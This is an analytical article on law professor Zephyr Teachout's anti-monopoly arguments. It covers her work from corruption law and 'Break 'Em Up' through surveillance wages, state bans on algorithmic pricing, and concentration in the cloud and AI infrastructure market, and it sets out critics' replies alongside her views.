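# Zephyr Teachout on AI, monopoly power and breaking up Big Tech

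## From corruption law to "Break 'Em Up" (to 2020)

Zephyr Teachout is an American law professor and a prominent writer in the anti-monopoly movement, a political tradition that treats concentrated private economic power as a threat to self-government. Her central claim is that a company can grow powerful enough to govern people, and that a democracy should prevent this by changing the structure of markets, without waiting for proof of a crime. Since 2021 she has applied this claim to pay set by algorithm, cloud computing and the companies that build artificial intelligence. These later writings are mostly short and rely on an argument she had developed by 2020, first about corruption and then about monopoly.

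Teachout teaches at Fordham Law School in New York, where her subjects include corporations, election law and antitrust, according to the Allard Prize's *Zephyr Teachout* (2024). Earlier she ran online organizing for Howard Dean's presidential campaign and was the first national director of the Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government. She ran unsuccessfully for governor of New York in 2014, Congress in 2016 and state attorney general in 2018. She was also a fellow at the think tank New America, in the research group that became the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly organization. She later joined the institute's board. In an interview about her 2020 book, she told Andy Fitch that New America pushed the group out within months of the group criticizing Google.

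### Corruption without a bribe

The current Supreme Court treats corruption as the exchange of money for an official act. In *Corruption in America*, Teachout (2014) argues that for most of the country's history judges used a broader definition, under which officials act corruptly when they use public power for private ends at the public's expense, whether or not anyone has paid them. *Quid Pro Con*, Teachout's reply to a reviewer, also applies the word to whole systems, which are corrupt when the people in them bend public power too far towards private ends. Her later writing relies heavily on this last sense, because it allows a legislature to be corrupt even if no member has taken a bribe.

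The book responds to *Citizens United* (2010), which let corporations spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. The Court lets legislatures restrict political money only to prevent corruption, so its definition of corruption determines which restrictions are allowed. Teachout objects that the justices took their definition from criminal bribery law, where it is narrow because a broad crime would be too vague to be fair to defendants, a concern unrelated to campaign finance.

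She thinks bribery law is a poor tool, however it is written. A narrow statute catches only clumsy offenders, such as William Jefferson, the congressman who hid cash in a freezer. A broad one, covering any "thing of value" given with intent to influence government, would reach a candidate who promises to help a teachers' group in return for its endorsement, and people in power could use it against their enemies. She prefers what lawyers call prophylactic rules, such as contribution limits, which apply to everyone and require no proof of motive. At the time, a single donor could give as much as $60,800 in a New York governor's race. A candidate who hopes for such sums has reason to please potential donors, even if nobody ever mentions a vote.

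The reviewer, Lee Drutman, had objected that courts can't use a concept that depends on "the public good" when nobody agrees what that is. Teachout answers with two imaginary lawmakers who disagree about whether to cap the number of charter schools. Fear of rich donors can keep either of them from acting on what they believe, and a court can recognize that constraint without deciding who is right about schools. This argument works well as a defense of contribution limits but less well for calling a particular company's lobbying corrupt, because the accuser then has to say what the public good required.

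Her use of history also drew doubt. *Citizens United and the Scope of Professor Teachout's Anti-Corruption Principle* (Tillman, 2012) summarizes an earlier law review article in which she found a free-standing principle against corruption in the Constitution, comparable to the separation of powers. The historian Jill Lepore questioned how much the founders' vocabulary should matter now. The law professor Michael Dorf thought the question fair, but added that the history could be read as a charge of hypocrisy against judges who profess to follow the founders (*Defining Corruption (Or How Tim Wu Could Become Governor of New York)*, Dorf on Law, 2014).

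### Companies that govern

Teachout's definition doesn't limit public power to officials. In *Market Structure and Political Law*, Teachout and Khan (2014) listed the ways large firms act like governments, by setting policy, regulating markets and levying what amount to taxes. They wrote that Bank of America and Exxon govern people's lives in a way that the local ice cream store does not. Lina Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies.

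Teachout (2018), in *The Problem of Monopolies & Corporate Public Corruption*, connected this to her account of corruption. She imagines a rich man in a small town who openly uses his money to elect a mayor and council that will cut his taxes. If only office-holders can be guilty of public corruption, he is at worst someone who corrupts others. Teachout instead asks who has "governing power", the capacity to make choices that govern others' lives. By that test, the man himself is corrupt, and so is a multinational that shapes tax or trade law for its own benefit, even if it does so legally.

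In her view, managers of such firms can hardly behave otherwise, because they owe duties to the company. In her thought experiment, a chief executive with $100 million to invest can earn a return of 5 percent by improving the production line or 50 percent by getting the tax code changed. Teachout thinks asking executives to be more public-spirited would amount to aristocracy, with unelected people ruling kindly. Her formula is "let them be selfish, but do not let them govern", which means keeping firms from growing large enough to govern.

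The essay describes two ways that scale leads to political power. A few firms can easily agree on what to ask of government, split the cost of lobbyists and notice when one of them doesn't pay its share, while thousands of firms cannot. And a company that makes up a noticeable part of the economy (she mentions 2 percent of national output) may not need to lobby, because legislators have to worry about what happens if it fails.

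Chicago school economists had feared the same corporate capture of government but drew the opposite lesson, that government should shrink so there would be less worth capturing. One of them, Richard Posner, argued that a firm that has secured its monopoly has less reason to keep seeking favors. Teachout replies that a firm that has already paid for its political operation will use it again to seek the next favor, and she cites the bank bailouts as a benefit that nobody could have predicted from existing subsidies.

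### Antitrust and the other legal tools

US antitrust law consists chiefly of the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914, which target monopolization, collusion and harmful mergers. Size alone is legal, and a monopolist breaks the law only through conduct that harms competition. For about four decades, courts have judged conduct mainly by whether it leaves buyers worse off, a test called the consumer welfare standard. Consumer welfare is the sum of buyers' gains across the market, and each buyer's gain is the most she would have paid minus the price. Someone who values a glass of wine at $15 and pays $10, for instance, gains $5. This example comes from *Economics or Populism?* (Hovenkamp, 2026), in which a Cornell law professor defends the standard and criticizes Teachout by name.

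Teachout told Fitch that the Reagan administration's appointees stripped antitrust of its democratic purposes and left it with little more than keeping prices low. Hovenkamp calls that a caricature. Quality and innovation also count, because they raise what buyers would pay, and when the defendant is the buyer, courts look at harm to its workers or suppliers. But this does not answer Teachout's deeper complaint, because by Hovenkamp's own account the standard deliberately leaves political power to other laws.

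The remedies she favors change what a company owns or what business it may be in. *Divestiture* is a forced sale or spin-off, such as Facebook having to give up Instagram. *Structural separation* bars a firm that owns essential infrastructure from also running businesses that compete on it. Amazon, for example, could run a marketplace or sell its own goods there, but not both. *Public utility regulation* leaves the owner in place but requires equal access and fair prices, and sometimes limits how the business may make money. American legislatures applied it to railroads, electricity and telephones, often on the theory that these were natural monopolies, meaning services that cost least when a single firm supplies everyone. McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, explains that antitrust struggles with natural monopolies because liability requires bad conduct,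 and a natural monopolist can dominate without any.

### The argument of "Break 'Em Up"

Teachout's book *Break 'Em Up* (2020) opens with chicken farmers. Reviewers mention three big processors (she named five to Fitch), and a farmer usually has to deal with whichever one dominates the region. The farmer borrows to build chicken houses to the processor's specifications, and the processor then dictates feed, lighting and water. *Sarah Chayes on Zephyr Teachout and Monopoly* (Chayes, 2020) recounts that pay varies from neighbor to neighbor and that the contract forbids farmers to compare it. The processor can also test a new feed on only some farms, and if the birds come out scrawny, those families lose income even though the processor has learned something useful.

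The New Republic illustrated the book's argument with the story of a couple named Crutchfield, who had built six houses on credit. Near the end of their first ten years, when they were about 60, their processor told them to upgrade three, which meant a new loan of $250,000 to $300,000. When they could not do it, the processor cancelled the contract and they went bankrupt.

People in the meat trade call this way of organizing an industry "chickenization". Teachout got the word from the journalist Chris Leonard and was already using it on the campaign trail, according to Truthdig's *New York Congressional Candidate Zephyr Teachout Is Trying to Stop the 'Chickenization'*. She sees the same arrangement at Uber, where a driver, like a farmer, is nominally independent, bears costs and risks, and works for a company that sees everyone's data while each worker sees only their own. Giving drivers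 legal ownership of their data would not help much, she told Fitch, because a company that can dictate the contract will set the price of that data at one cent.

Teachout then turns to private arbitration, in which a worker or customer gives up the right to sue and agrees in advance to have disputes decided, usually in secret, by a privately paid judge. The New Republic retells her history of it. In 1974 the Supreme Court let a Black worker, Harrell Alexander, take a discrimination claim to federal court although he had already lost in union arbitration. A young corporate lawyer, Jay Waks, saw an opportunity in getting around that ruling and promoted arbitration as a way to cut litigation costs. In 1991 the Court held Robert Gilmer, who said his firm had dismissed him because of his age, to the arbitration agreement he had signed. About 2 percent of employment contracts had such a clause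 at the time, and by 2020 more than half of private, non-union ones did. Teachout calls the reasoning behind this "a fantasy of choice", because few people can bargain over the terms of a job or a phone contract.

The spread of the clauses is well documented, but it's less clear that monopoly caused it. Teachout concedes in the Fitch interview that one can exist without the other. In her example, a worker turns down a job at IHOP and finds the same clause at the McDonald's next door. The two companies are competitors, and breaking up either would not obviously remove the clause, whereas a law against such clauses would.

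Her strongest example of private government is the online marketplace. A maker of shoes or frisbees can't realistically stay off Amazon, she argues, so Amazon can effectively set the maker's prices, raise its own fees and use a secret ranking to decide which sellers customers see. If shoes cost $50 on Amazon and $60 on the maker's own site, everyone buys them on Amazon. Sellers end up competing to please the platform when they should be competing to make a better product. This is why she defines a monopoly as a company with "so much power that it sets the terms of an interaction", as quoted in The New Republic. This definition covers the poultry processor and Amazon, but it is loose enough that, taken literally, it also covers a great many ordinary employers with take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

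One chapter is titled "No, You Don't Have to Boycott Amazon". Teachout told Publishers Weekly that avoiding a company this entangled in daily life is like boycotting public water, and that people with the least power are least able to do it. She is more bothered that people who still shop at Amazon feel guilty and conclude that they have lost their standing to object. She wants them to act as citizens, who can change the law. She would split up drug companies but nationalize health insurance, and she proposes statutory limits on the size of firms.

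### The 2020 essay on advertising

Also in 2020, Teachout and K. Sabeel Rahman, a law professor who works on public utilities, published an essay through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They describe two ways Google and Facebook were taking over the public sphere. Their platforms had become the place where people get news and argue about politics, and the companies were also offering cities public services in return for data, such as the thousands of free Wi-Fi kiosks that a Google-backed project put up in New York.

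The authors trace five harms to these companies' business of selling ads targeted at individuals. Users must submit to surveillance to take part. The companies profit from keeping people on the site as long as possible, to the point of something like addiction. They prioritize inflammatory material because people share it. They can change the rules overnight, as Facebook did with its policy on fact-checking political ads. And each user sees something different, even though the space feels shared.

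They ask the reader to imagine a public library funded the same way. It would record every page turn. It would have reason to keep visitors inside as long as possible, and to put the most incendiary titles by the door and the careful histories at the back. Patrons who knew someone was watching would hesitate to pick up a pamphlet against the government.

Rahman and Teachout acknowledge that advertising had paid for news since the penny papers of the 1830s. But a paper like the *New York Sun* sold ads suited to its readership in general, could be sued for libel, and never became essential. Because of these differences, they would bar essential infrastructure from running on surveillance or targeted advertising. They present the ban as ordinary utility law, which has long limited how owners of necessary services may charge for them. Users could pay fees instead. Facebook then took in about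 $55 billion a year from 2.2 billion users, or $25 each, a calculation the authors acknowledge is rough. That average spans rich and poor countries, so an American would presumably have to pay more.

They supported break-ups too but thought them insufficient, because two half-sized Facebooks funded by targeted ads would both still have an incentive to monitor their users and hold their attention, and competition might strengthen that incentive. They also saw some value in having many people on the same communication tools, which break-ups would reduce. They left open which parts of a company like Google should count as a utility and whether the ban would survive a free-speech challenge.

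### The case against break-ups

Hovenkamp first disputes the political premise that concentration buys influence. If it did, concentrated industries should lobby more, but he relies on a study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani that found no statistically significant link between concentration and lobbying. The second-biggest lobbyist from 1999 to 2017 was the National Association of Realtors, whose members work in an extremely unconcentrated trade, and no Big Tech company made the top twenty for the period. He reports that other economists found in 2024 that mergers increase lobbying, and increase it more when the merging firms are large, but he does not think this shows that concentration is a main cause. He concludes that the companies created by a break-up would still be free to lobby together through a trade association, which the Constitution protects.

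This weakens one of the two mechanisms in Teachout's 2018 essay, the claim that many small firms find it hard to organize. It barely affects the other, which is that a company too large for legislators to let fail has influence that lobbying totals would not capture. Amazon's power over a frisbee seller doesn't depend on Congress either. Hovenkamp would rather regulate political money directly, and compares break-ups to banning all fast cars because some people speed near a school. Teachout wants campaign finance laws too, but the Court has struck many of them down. Hovenkamp replies that judges would be just as hostile to an antitrust law meant to curb political influence.

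The economic evidence is also in dispute. Noah Smith, an economics writer who supported the movement for years, explained why he left it in Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*. Several research teams have found that the concentration of employers in local job markets has fallen in recent decades even as national concentration rose, and economists disagree about whether markups (prices relative to costs) have risen. Smith also accuses the movement of monomania and points out that two of its targets, grocery stores and health insurers, have thin profit margins. The publisher's description of Teachout's *Break 'Em Up* gives some support to the charge of monomania, calling monopolies "the root cause of many of the issues" that progressives care about.

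Teachout's case does not depend on high prices. She told Fitch that drug companies would still have too much power even if they surprised everyone with cheap medicine. The dispute over markups therefore matters less to her than to an economist who wants antitrust to lower prices. The findings on local job markets are more of a problem for her, because she also argues that monopolization costs American workers as much as $300 a month on average, and that claim depends on employers having real power over local wages.

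Critics also worry about how judges would apply a goal like protecting democracy. Hovenkamp asks how many break-ups would be enough, and thinks the answer could be whatever one likes. Crane (2024) warns that antitrust officials would have to weigh openly which groups deserve protection. Teachout had responded in 2018 to the objection that such a goal is vague by noting that legislatures set speed limits even though no magic number is correct. In *Democracy and Law in the New American Antitrust*, Teachout (2023) answered more fully that the question should be taken away from judges. She writes that people who fear private power should want simple rules that the public can read, with little case-by-case economics. Vaheesan (2018) had similarly replied that clear rules spare economists from having to weigh political effects against economic ones in each case.

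A judge could easily apply a cap on size, but someone still has to choose the cap, and one set too low would sacrifice the advantages of scale. Hovenkamp's example is the pools that license music on behalf of thousands of musicians for a single fee. They greatly concentrate the market, but without them a radio station would have to bargain with every songwriter. Strict separation would also stop Nintendo from making games for its own console. He adds that firms that expect to be punished for growing will invest less in anything that might make them grow.

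Teachout accepts that some services may need a single provider, and told Fitch that these should be heavily regulated or even publicly owned. She therefore concedes the efficiency argument for part of the economy, but that part still has to be identified. McNish would judge individual assets rather than whole firms, so Google's index of the web might count as a natural monopoly that rivals should be able to use, while its ranking algorithms would stay open to competition.

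## Pay and prices set by algorithm (2021 to 2026)

After *Break 'Em Up*, Teachout turned to the data that employers gather about their workers and how it might affect their pay. Her 2022 essay for The New York Review of Books describes cameras that track long-haul truckers' eyes and hands all day, and call-center software that flashes when an agent talks too fast or pauses too long. Business professors at Cornell and McMaster had surveyed call centers and found that monitoring caused workers as much stress as abusive customers did. Teachout also recalls working on a wealthy writer's household staff in 1995. The staff ate lunch together and complained about their boss until one of them began to suspect that the writer was listening in. A few weeks later the maid lost her job, perhaps for another reason, and the lunches gradually stopped.

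Teachout thinks people learn to act together, in a union or in politics, partly by talking freely with their coworkers. She takes a premise from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in *Private Government* that employment is a form of government, and for most people a more immediate one than Washington. Anderson answers the objection that workers can quit by comparing it to saying "Mussolini wasn't a dictator, because Italians could emigrate". If Anderson is right, Teachout's account of companies that govern applies to their own staff as well as to suppliers and legislatures.

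Teachout had already predicted in January 2022, in The Nation's *When Big Brother Is Your Boss*, that within ten years people would come to accept "surveillance wages" unless something stopped the trend. Such wages change constantly, respond to each worker's behavior and differ from a coworker's. She gave three reasons to expect them: employers in concentrated labor markets can dictate terms, unions have become too weak to bargain over bonuses, and companies can now buy the necessary software off the shelf. She thought the change would come quietly, as it did when Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one tailored to each user. She concedes in her later essay that there may be "limited proof" of such pay in traditional workplaces, though her ten-year prediction runs until 2032.

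The same month, Teachout went to work for New York Attorney General Letitia James. Fordham Law School's *Zephyr Teachout To Join NY Attorney General’s Office* (2022), dated January 25, announced that she was taking a leave of absence to become special advisor and senior counsel for economic justice, but her Fordham profile dates the leave to 2021. WGXC's *Teachout goes to work for James* (2022) reports that she had briefly run for James's job and withdrew when James decided to seek re-election. It also reports that she praised James's efforts to modernize the state's antitrust law. A biography published by EPIC, a privacy organization, lists the post among her past jobs. These sources give no end date and mention no case, investigation or bill that she worked on, so they don't show what part, if any, she played in the office's record on antitrust, price gouging or technology.

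### Five kinds of variable pay

*Algorithmic Personalized Wages* (Teachout, 2023) sorts the new techniques into five types, and *Surveillance Wages*, a shorter version for a law blog, gives examples. One type ties pay to productivity, which is an old idea, but employers can now measure productivity far more finely. Amazon tracks where its warehouse workers are and can dock their pay in real time for a long break. Another type uses bonuses and demerits, often presented as a game. Amazon has put games such as MissionRacer and Dragon Duel into some warehouses, and one worker reported that managers rewarded success with "Swag Bucks" that workers could spend.

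Behavioral wages depend on what an employer can learn about a worker's life and habits. An employer might buy data showing that a worker is in debt and offer her less because she can't afford to hold out for another job. Dynamic wages move with supply and demand, as when a caregiver's rate depends on the time of day. A company may also vary wages as an experiment. Instacart, the grocery delivery company, began with a flat rate per item, then added bonuses and adjustments for weight and distance until workers could no longer tell how it calculated their pay.

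The debt example is hypothetical, and Teachout says that behavioral wages are the type with the fewest known cases. This is a weakness, because they also best fit the phrase "surveillance wages", whereas a higher rate for night shifts requires no personal data.

She expects the five techniques to widen economic and racial inequality and to weaken solidarity, since coworkers on different and secret terms have less to bargain over together. She emphasizes humiliation most. Workers develop what she calls "rational paranoia," in which they know that the company rewards, punishes and experiments on them, but not which of these explains this week's pay. One of the poultry farmers she interviewed for her book described the same uncertainty about his monthly check. A worker in this position may keep her politics to herself even if her employer never looks at the data. Teachout cites a survey in which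 16 percent of workers said they had experienced or witnessed political retaliation on the job, though she acknowledges it is unclear how much employers deliberately track politics.

### Who gains from individual wages

In a hypothetical example, two drivers would accept $9 and $12 for the same trip. A company that must pay them equally has to offer $12 each to hire both, for a total of $24. If it knows each driver's minimum, it can pay $9 and $12, for a total of $21. The second driver still earns $12, but the first loses $3 to the company for reasons unrelated to how well either of them drives.

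Economists would reply that this assumes the company hires both drivers in any case. Suppose each trip brings in only $13. A company that must pay everyone the same wage would keep $2 if it hired both drivers at $12, but $4 if it hired only the first at $9, so it would not hire the second. With individual wages, it hires both and keeps $5. The first driver earns $9 either way, and the second gets work. In this example, individual wages lower the first driver's pay only if a trip brings in more than $15, because below that the company would pay her $9 under a single wage too.

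The same reasoning applies to shoppers. A store that must set one price may choose one that poorer customers can't pay, and an individual discount lets them buy. The National Retail Federation told a New York court that algorithmic pricing saves customers money, according to Law360's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025). This defense works better for prices than for wages. Shoppers with little money will often refuse a high price, which gives a seller who knows their limits reason to charge them less. But workers with little money will often accept a low wage, so an employer who knows their limits has reason to pay them less. Even with prices, a seller may learn that a shopper has no car and no other store nearby, and charge her more.

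Variable pay can also reward effort. A packer paid a fixed sum per box has a reason to pack more, because she earns more. But she has to know the rate, and Teachout's complaint is largely about pay that workers cannot calculate. Teachout also cites the Hawthorne studies, experiments that began at an Illinois factory in the late 1920s. By her account, paying faster workers more did not raise output, but the group's standards did. These studies are weak evidence for a general claim about incentives.

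Teachout's article proposes stronger antitrust enforcement and limits or bans on "first-degree" discrimination in pay, the economists' term for setting each person's deal at that person's limit. In the blog version she adds that large employers should pay by job on a structured scale, and that the law should forbid collecting some kinds of data. In The Nation she also wanted to break up the corporations pioneering these methods. A break-up would help the $9 driver if it gave her a second company to drive for. It would do less to limit use of the software, which small employers can buy too. As with arbitration clauses, a rule about the practice itself, such as Teachout's pay scale, addresses the problem more directly.

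### The evidence from drivers and software vendors

Veena Dubal, a law professor and anthropologist at the University of California, Irvine, has made the most detailed study of such pay. For *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023), she spent several years with California ride-hail drivers who were organizing, both before and after Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that exempted their companies from the state's ordinary wage rules. She defines algorithmic wage discrimination as different hourly pay for broadly similar work, set by changing formulas that draw on data such as location, behavior and demand. She includes how trips are assigned, because this largely determines a driver's hourly earnings. The drivers who depended most on this income frequently compared the work to gambling.

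Dubal's method is a good way to learn how drivers experience their pay, but it can't establish how the companies calculate it. Her subjects were also organizing, so they may have been more dissatisfied than most drivers. Drivers sitting next to each other have recorded different base pay for the same ride, which shows that offers vary but not why. Uber says that claims of variable pricing based on user profiles are "completely unfounded", and Dubal notes that outsiders have no way to check.

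Dubal also disagrees with Teachout about what to call the practice. Teachout called it "labor price discrimination" in a 2021 lecture. Dubal prefers to speak of wages, because Americans are used to minimum-wage laws but suspicious of price controls.

Dubal points to hospital staffing software and a dispute at IBM Japan as evidence beyond gig work. In 2019 the company introduced a "compensation advisor" based on its Watson software. According to a report on the case, performance ratings for that summer's bonuses averaged 63.6 percent for union members and 100 percent for other employees. IBM refused to explain how the software evaluated people, and the union filed a complaint with Tokyo's labor commission. The gap is large, but human managers who disliked the union could also have produced it.

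Dubal then looked for wider evidence with Wilneida Negrón, a political scientist. They examined 500 vendors of AI products for managing workers and published the results in *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, released by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization that studies inequality. They judged 20 of the vendors to be at high risk of producing surveillance wages. Five sell to customer service departments, four to health care, one to delivery companies and one to manufacturers, and the other nine sell across industries. Sixteen of the 20 connect their products directly to payroll or personnel systems, and most don't let workers see the data or reasoning behind their pay. Dubal and Negrón name Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive among the companies using such tools.

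The audit shows that ordinary employers can buy software capable of varying pay, and that some large ones have bought such software. But Dubal and Negrón studied the products, not what workers were actually paid, and they write that certain tools "very likely" lead to automated wages or that they "suspect" customers use them this way. A company might instead use the same software to decide whom to train. The 20 vendors are 4 percent of the sample, and because Dubal and Negrón selected them for risk, the figure of 16 in 20 can't be applied to the industry.

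Equitable Growth opens with the story of Nicole, a health care worker who drove for Lyft on Saturdays until she had made $200 towards her mortgage. Within two months her daily earnings had fallen by as much as $50, and over the next year they fell by another $50, so she began driving on Sundays too. Nicole could not tell whether Lyft had found out how little she would accept, as Teachout fears companies will do, or whether her city had more drivers or fewer riders.

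Algorithmic pay may also spread to ordinary jobs as those jobs become gig work. A Roosevelt Institute report that Dubal and Teachout have cited describes nurses whose pay depends on an algorithmic bidding war. None of this evidence shows how many people outside gig work have individually calculated wages, so Teachout's ten-year prediction remains unproven.

### The 2025 proposal for a ban

In *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages*, Dubal and Teachout (2025) extended the argument to consumers. They published the report in February 2025 with thirteen organizations, including the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, and called on states to ban both surveillance pricing and surveillance wages. The report describes how a company collects data about a person, uses an algorithm to infer her "pain point" and sets the price or wage accordingly. In one hypothetical case, an airline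 raises the fare for someone who has been reading obituaries and may need to get to a funeral.

The documented cases are less personalized. Staples and the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, varied prices by zip code, which treats everyone in a neighborhood alike. The report also draws on a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission study, which found vendors marketing tools for more personalized pricing to grocers, clothing stores and other retailers. The report acknowledges that it is hard to measure how many companies use them.

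The authors found gaps in existing law. Discrimination law mostly covers areas such as jobs, housing and credit, and often protects only workers classed as employees. The federal credit reporting law covers data from outside agencies but not data a company gathers itself.

They would therefore prohibit individualized prices and wages based on surveillance data, without requiring proof of market power, harm to competition or discrimination. Fees would count as part of the price. Wages would include conditions such as scheduling, and the ban would protect contractors as well as employees. Companies could still give openly disclosed discounts and wage premiums, such as senior discounts and cost-of-living raises, and could adjust prices and wages as costs or market conditions changed. If a state allowed any further exception, a company would have to prove it qualified, since only the company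 can see its data. State attorneys general and private individuals could both sue.

This is the kind of simple rule that Teachout prefers to case-by-case economics, and it would apply equally to a small shop and Amazon. It is narrower than her 2023 list. It would still allow clearly disclosed productivity bonuses and most dynamic wages, because those wages respond to market conditions. It might also allow a company to assign different wages at random to see who quits, because the company would not be using personal data to choose them. The ban would not cover Project Nessie, an Amazon algorithm that the report itself uses as an example. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon used it to raise prices wherever rivals were likely to follow, which depended on data about competitors rather than individual shoppers.

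### State laws by late 2026

New York began with a 2025 disclosure law. It requires a business that sets a price using a customer's personal data to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", as quoted in Mass Market Retailers' *Court dismisses NRF challenge to algorithmic pricing disclosure*. The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the state was forcing its members to make a misleading statement. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, which made the law enforceable, as Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* explains. The federation appealed, and in February James's office filed the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) defending the law. Teachout is not among the lawyers listed on the brief.

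A shopper who reads the notice still doesn't know whether she is paying more than other customers. On June 4, 2026, the legislature went further and passed the One Fair Price Act. It would ban prices set even partly by an algorithm that uses personal data to charge customers different amounts for the same thing, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). Stores could keep loyalty programs, coupons, and discounts for veterans and seniors. They could also keep changing prices by algorithm if they disclosed it and didn't use customers' personal data, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on the bill and was still considering it in mid-November.

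Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have enacted laws against surveillance pricing. New Jersey's, signed in July 2026, applies to groceries and covers data from in-store cameras and sensors as well as online tracking, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). It also bans new electronic shelf labels for one year. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group that Teachout advises, considers Maryland's law weaker than it sounds because it covers only grocery stores and leaves a loophole for customers who consent. The group made this criticism in *Gov. Polis’s Surveillance Pricing Veto Aligns with Big Tech*, its statement on a later veto in Colorado.

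Cities have also restricted surveillance pricing. Seattle did so for large grocery retailers in September 2026, and in November New York's City Council approved a ban covering all types of retailers. Berthiaume (2026), in *New York City bans surveillance pricing*, reports fines of up to $1,000 per violation, with each affected customer or transaction counted as a separate violation. Small businesses can avoid a fine by promptly fixing the problem.

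All of these measures concern what shoppers pay. In 2026, Colorado's legislature passed a bill that also covered wages and came much closer to what Dubal and Teachout had proposed. It applied to algorithms that analyze "surveillance data", which Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages* (2026) describes as information from the observation, inference or surveillance of consumers or workers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill, arguing that the definition was so broad that it would cover useful pricing and pay tools.

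Polis vetoed the bill on June 2, writing that it was too broad and could discourage discounts, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). EPIC replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill had exempted a long list of discounts. The veto also blocked the bill's rules on pay, which would have barred companies like Uber and Lyft from using personal data to pay drivers differently.

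## Cloud ownership and the AI market (2025 to 2026)

In *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, a June 2025 column for The Nation, Teachout (2025) considers who owns the computers that AI runs on and compares information technology to farmland. Flat, fertile ground along the Hudson River suited large estates, which led to hierarchical local government, while Vermont's stony hills suited small farms and town meetings. The land made these outcomes easier but didn't dictate them. Teachout thinks data centers, chips and cables now shape political power in a similar way, and that people miss this because they imagine the cloud as weightless and technology as neutral. Barack Obama called digital technologies tools, and Noam Chomsky compared technology to a hammer, which its owner can use for good or ill. She thinks such descriptions obscure who owns the technology.

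Teachout argues that AI needs data centers, which now also hold most business data, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of this market. In her account, they protect their position by keeping prices opaque, charging customers different amounts for the same service, making it hard to leave and steering users of their other products to their cloud services, and then use that position to get ahead in AI. She calls it "an untenable conflict of interest" for a company to own infrastructure and also run services that depend on it, the same objection she had made to Amazon's marketplace.

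Most of her evidence comes from *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, a May 2025 report by the Open Markets Institute, whose board she had joined. She takes from it the market share, the list of tactics and the judgment that high entry costs make concentration likely, though not inevitable. Competition authorities had found many of the same tactics. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* lists French and British findings on restricted data transfers, high fees for moving data out, and the bundling of cloud services with office software.

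The institute also warns of threats to democracy, but Teachout adds the comparison with farmland, the attack on neutrality, and the claim that society now depends more on these companies than on the big banks. She writes that the companies know governments can't let them fail and can use this to dictate policy, which was one of the two mechanisms in her 2018 essay. She gives no example of a policy they obtained this way.

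### How concentrated the cloud is

Teachout's "over two-thirds" was slightly high by the most widely used measure. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the three companies' share of business spending on cloud infrastructure at 63 percent in the third quarter of 2025, up from 62 percent a year earlier. Amazon had 29 percent, Microsoft 20 and Google 13. She also says nearly $700 billion a year is spent on off-site data storage, but that figure appears to cover cloud services of every kind. Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) values that whole market at $632 billion in 2023.

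CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives the three companies 67 percent of the market, again using Synergy's data. But Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that over the year to the third quarter Google gained three percentage points, Amazon lost three and Microsoft also lost share. Those changes would leave the total no higher than in 2025, so the 63 and 67 percent figures probably measure slightly different things. By either figure, the three companies still dominate a market that grew from $107 billion to $168 billion a quarter in one year.

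One newcomer, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. That is about 1 percent of the market. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, notes that CoreWeave was deep in debt and depended almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft for its business. Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten in the third quarter of 2026, but Synergy ranks companies by what customers spend with them, which can include spending on machines the companies rent from others.

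A share of about two-thirds isn't unusual for American infrastructure. Ramzanali puts the top three airlines' share of their market at 63 percent and the top three broadband providers' at 68 percent. The International Center for Law & Economics, which argued against a British regulator's findings on the cloud, says large shares may reflect efficiency and investment. It also notes that cloud services make up only about 7 to 12 percent of IT spending, since companies can still run their own machines. That argument applies better to an insurance company's payroll than to an AI startup, which can't easily build a data center.

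The Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a submission to the European Union, cites profit margins of 20 to 40 percent as a sign of weak competition. Weak competition could explain high margins, but so could short supply in a fast-growing business. Teachout's complaint depends less on the cloud owners' market shares than on what else they sell.

### Outages and dependence

Teachout warns that the collapse of one of the three companies could close hospitals and bring "societal mayhem". None has collapsed, but there have been serious outages. The Open Markets Institute recounts that a Google Cloud outage disrupted Spotify and the internet company Cloudflare in the same month as her column. In *The State as Tenant*, Commuri (2026) describes how a malfunction at a single company's Virginia data center, with no attack involved, suspended core functions of a national government.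 Commuri counts it as the seventh major cloud outage in five years to disrupt critical public infrastructure.

Divestiture would do little about this. If Amazon spun off its cloud business, a fault in Virginia would still take down the same customers. Breaking each cloud into several companies might help, but Teachout doesn't ask for that in the column. The Open Markets Institute proposes more relevant measures, including regular stress tests and rules requiring clouds to work together, so that a hospital could keep running on one when another fails.

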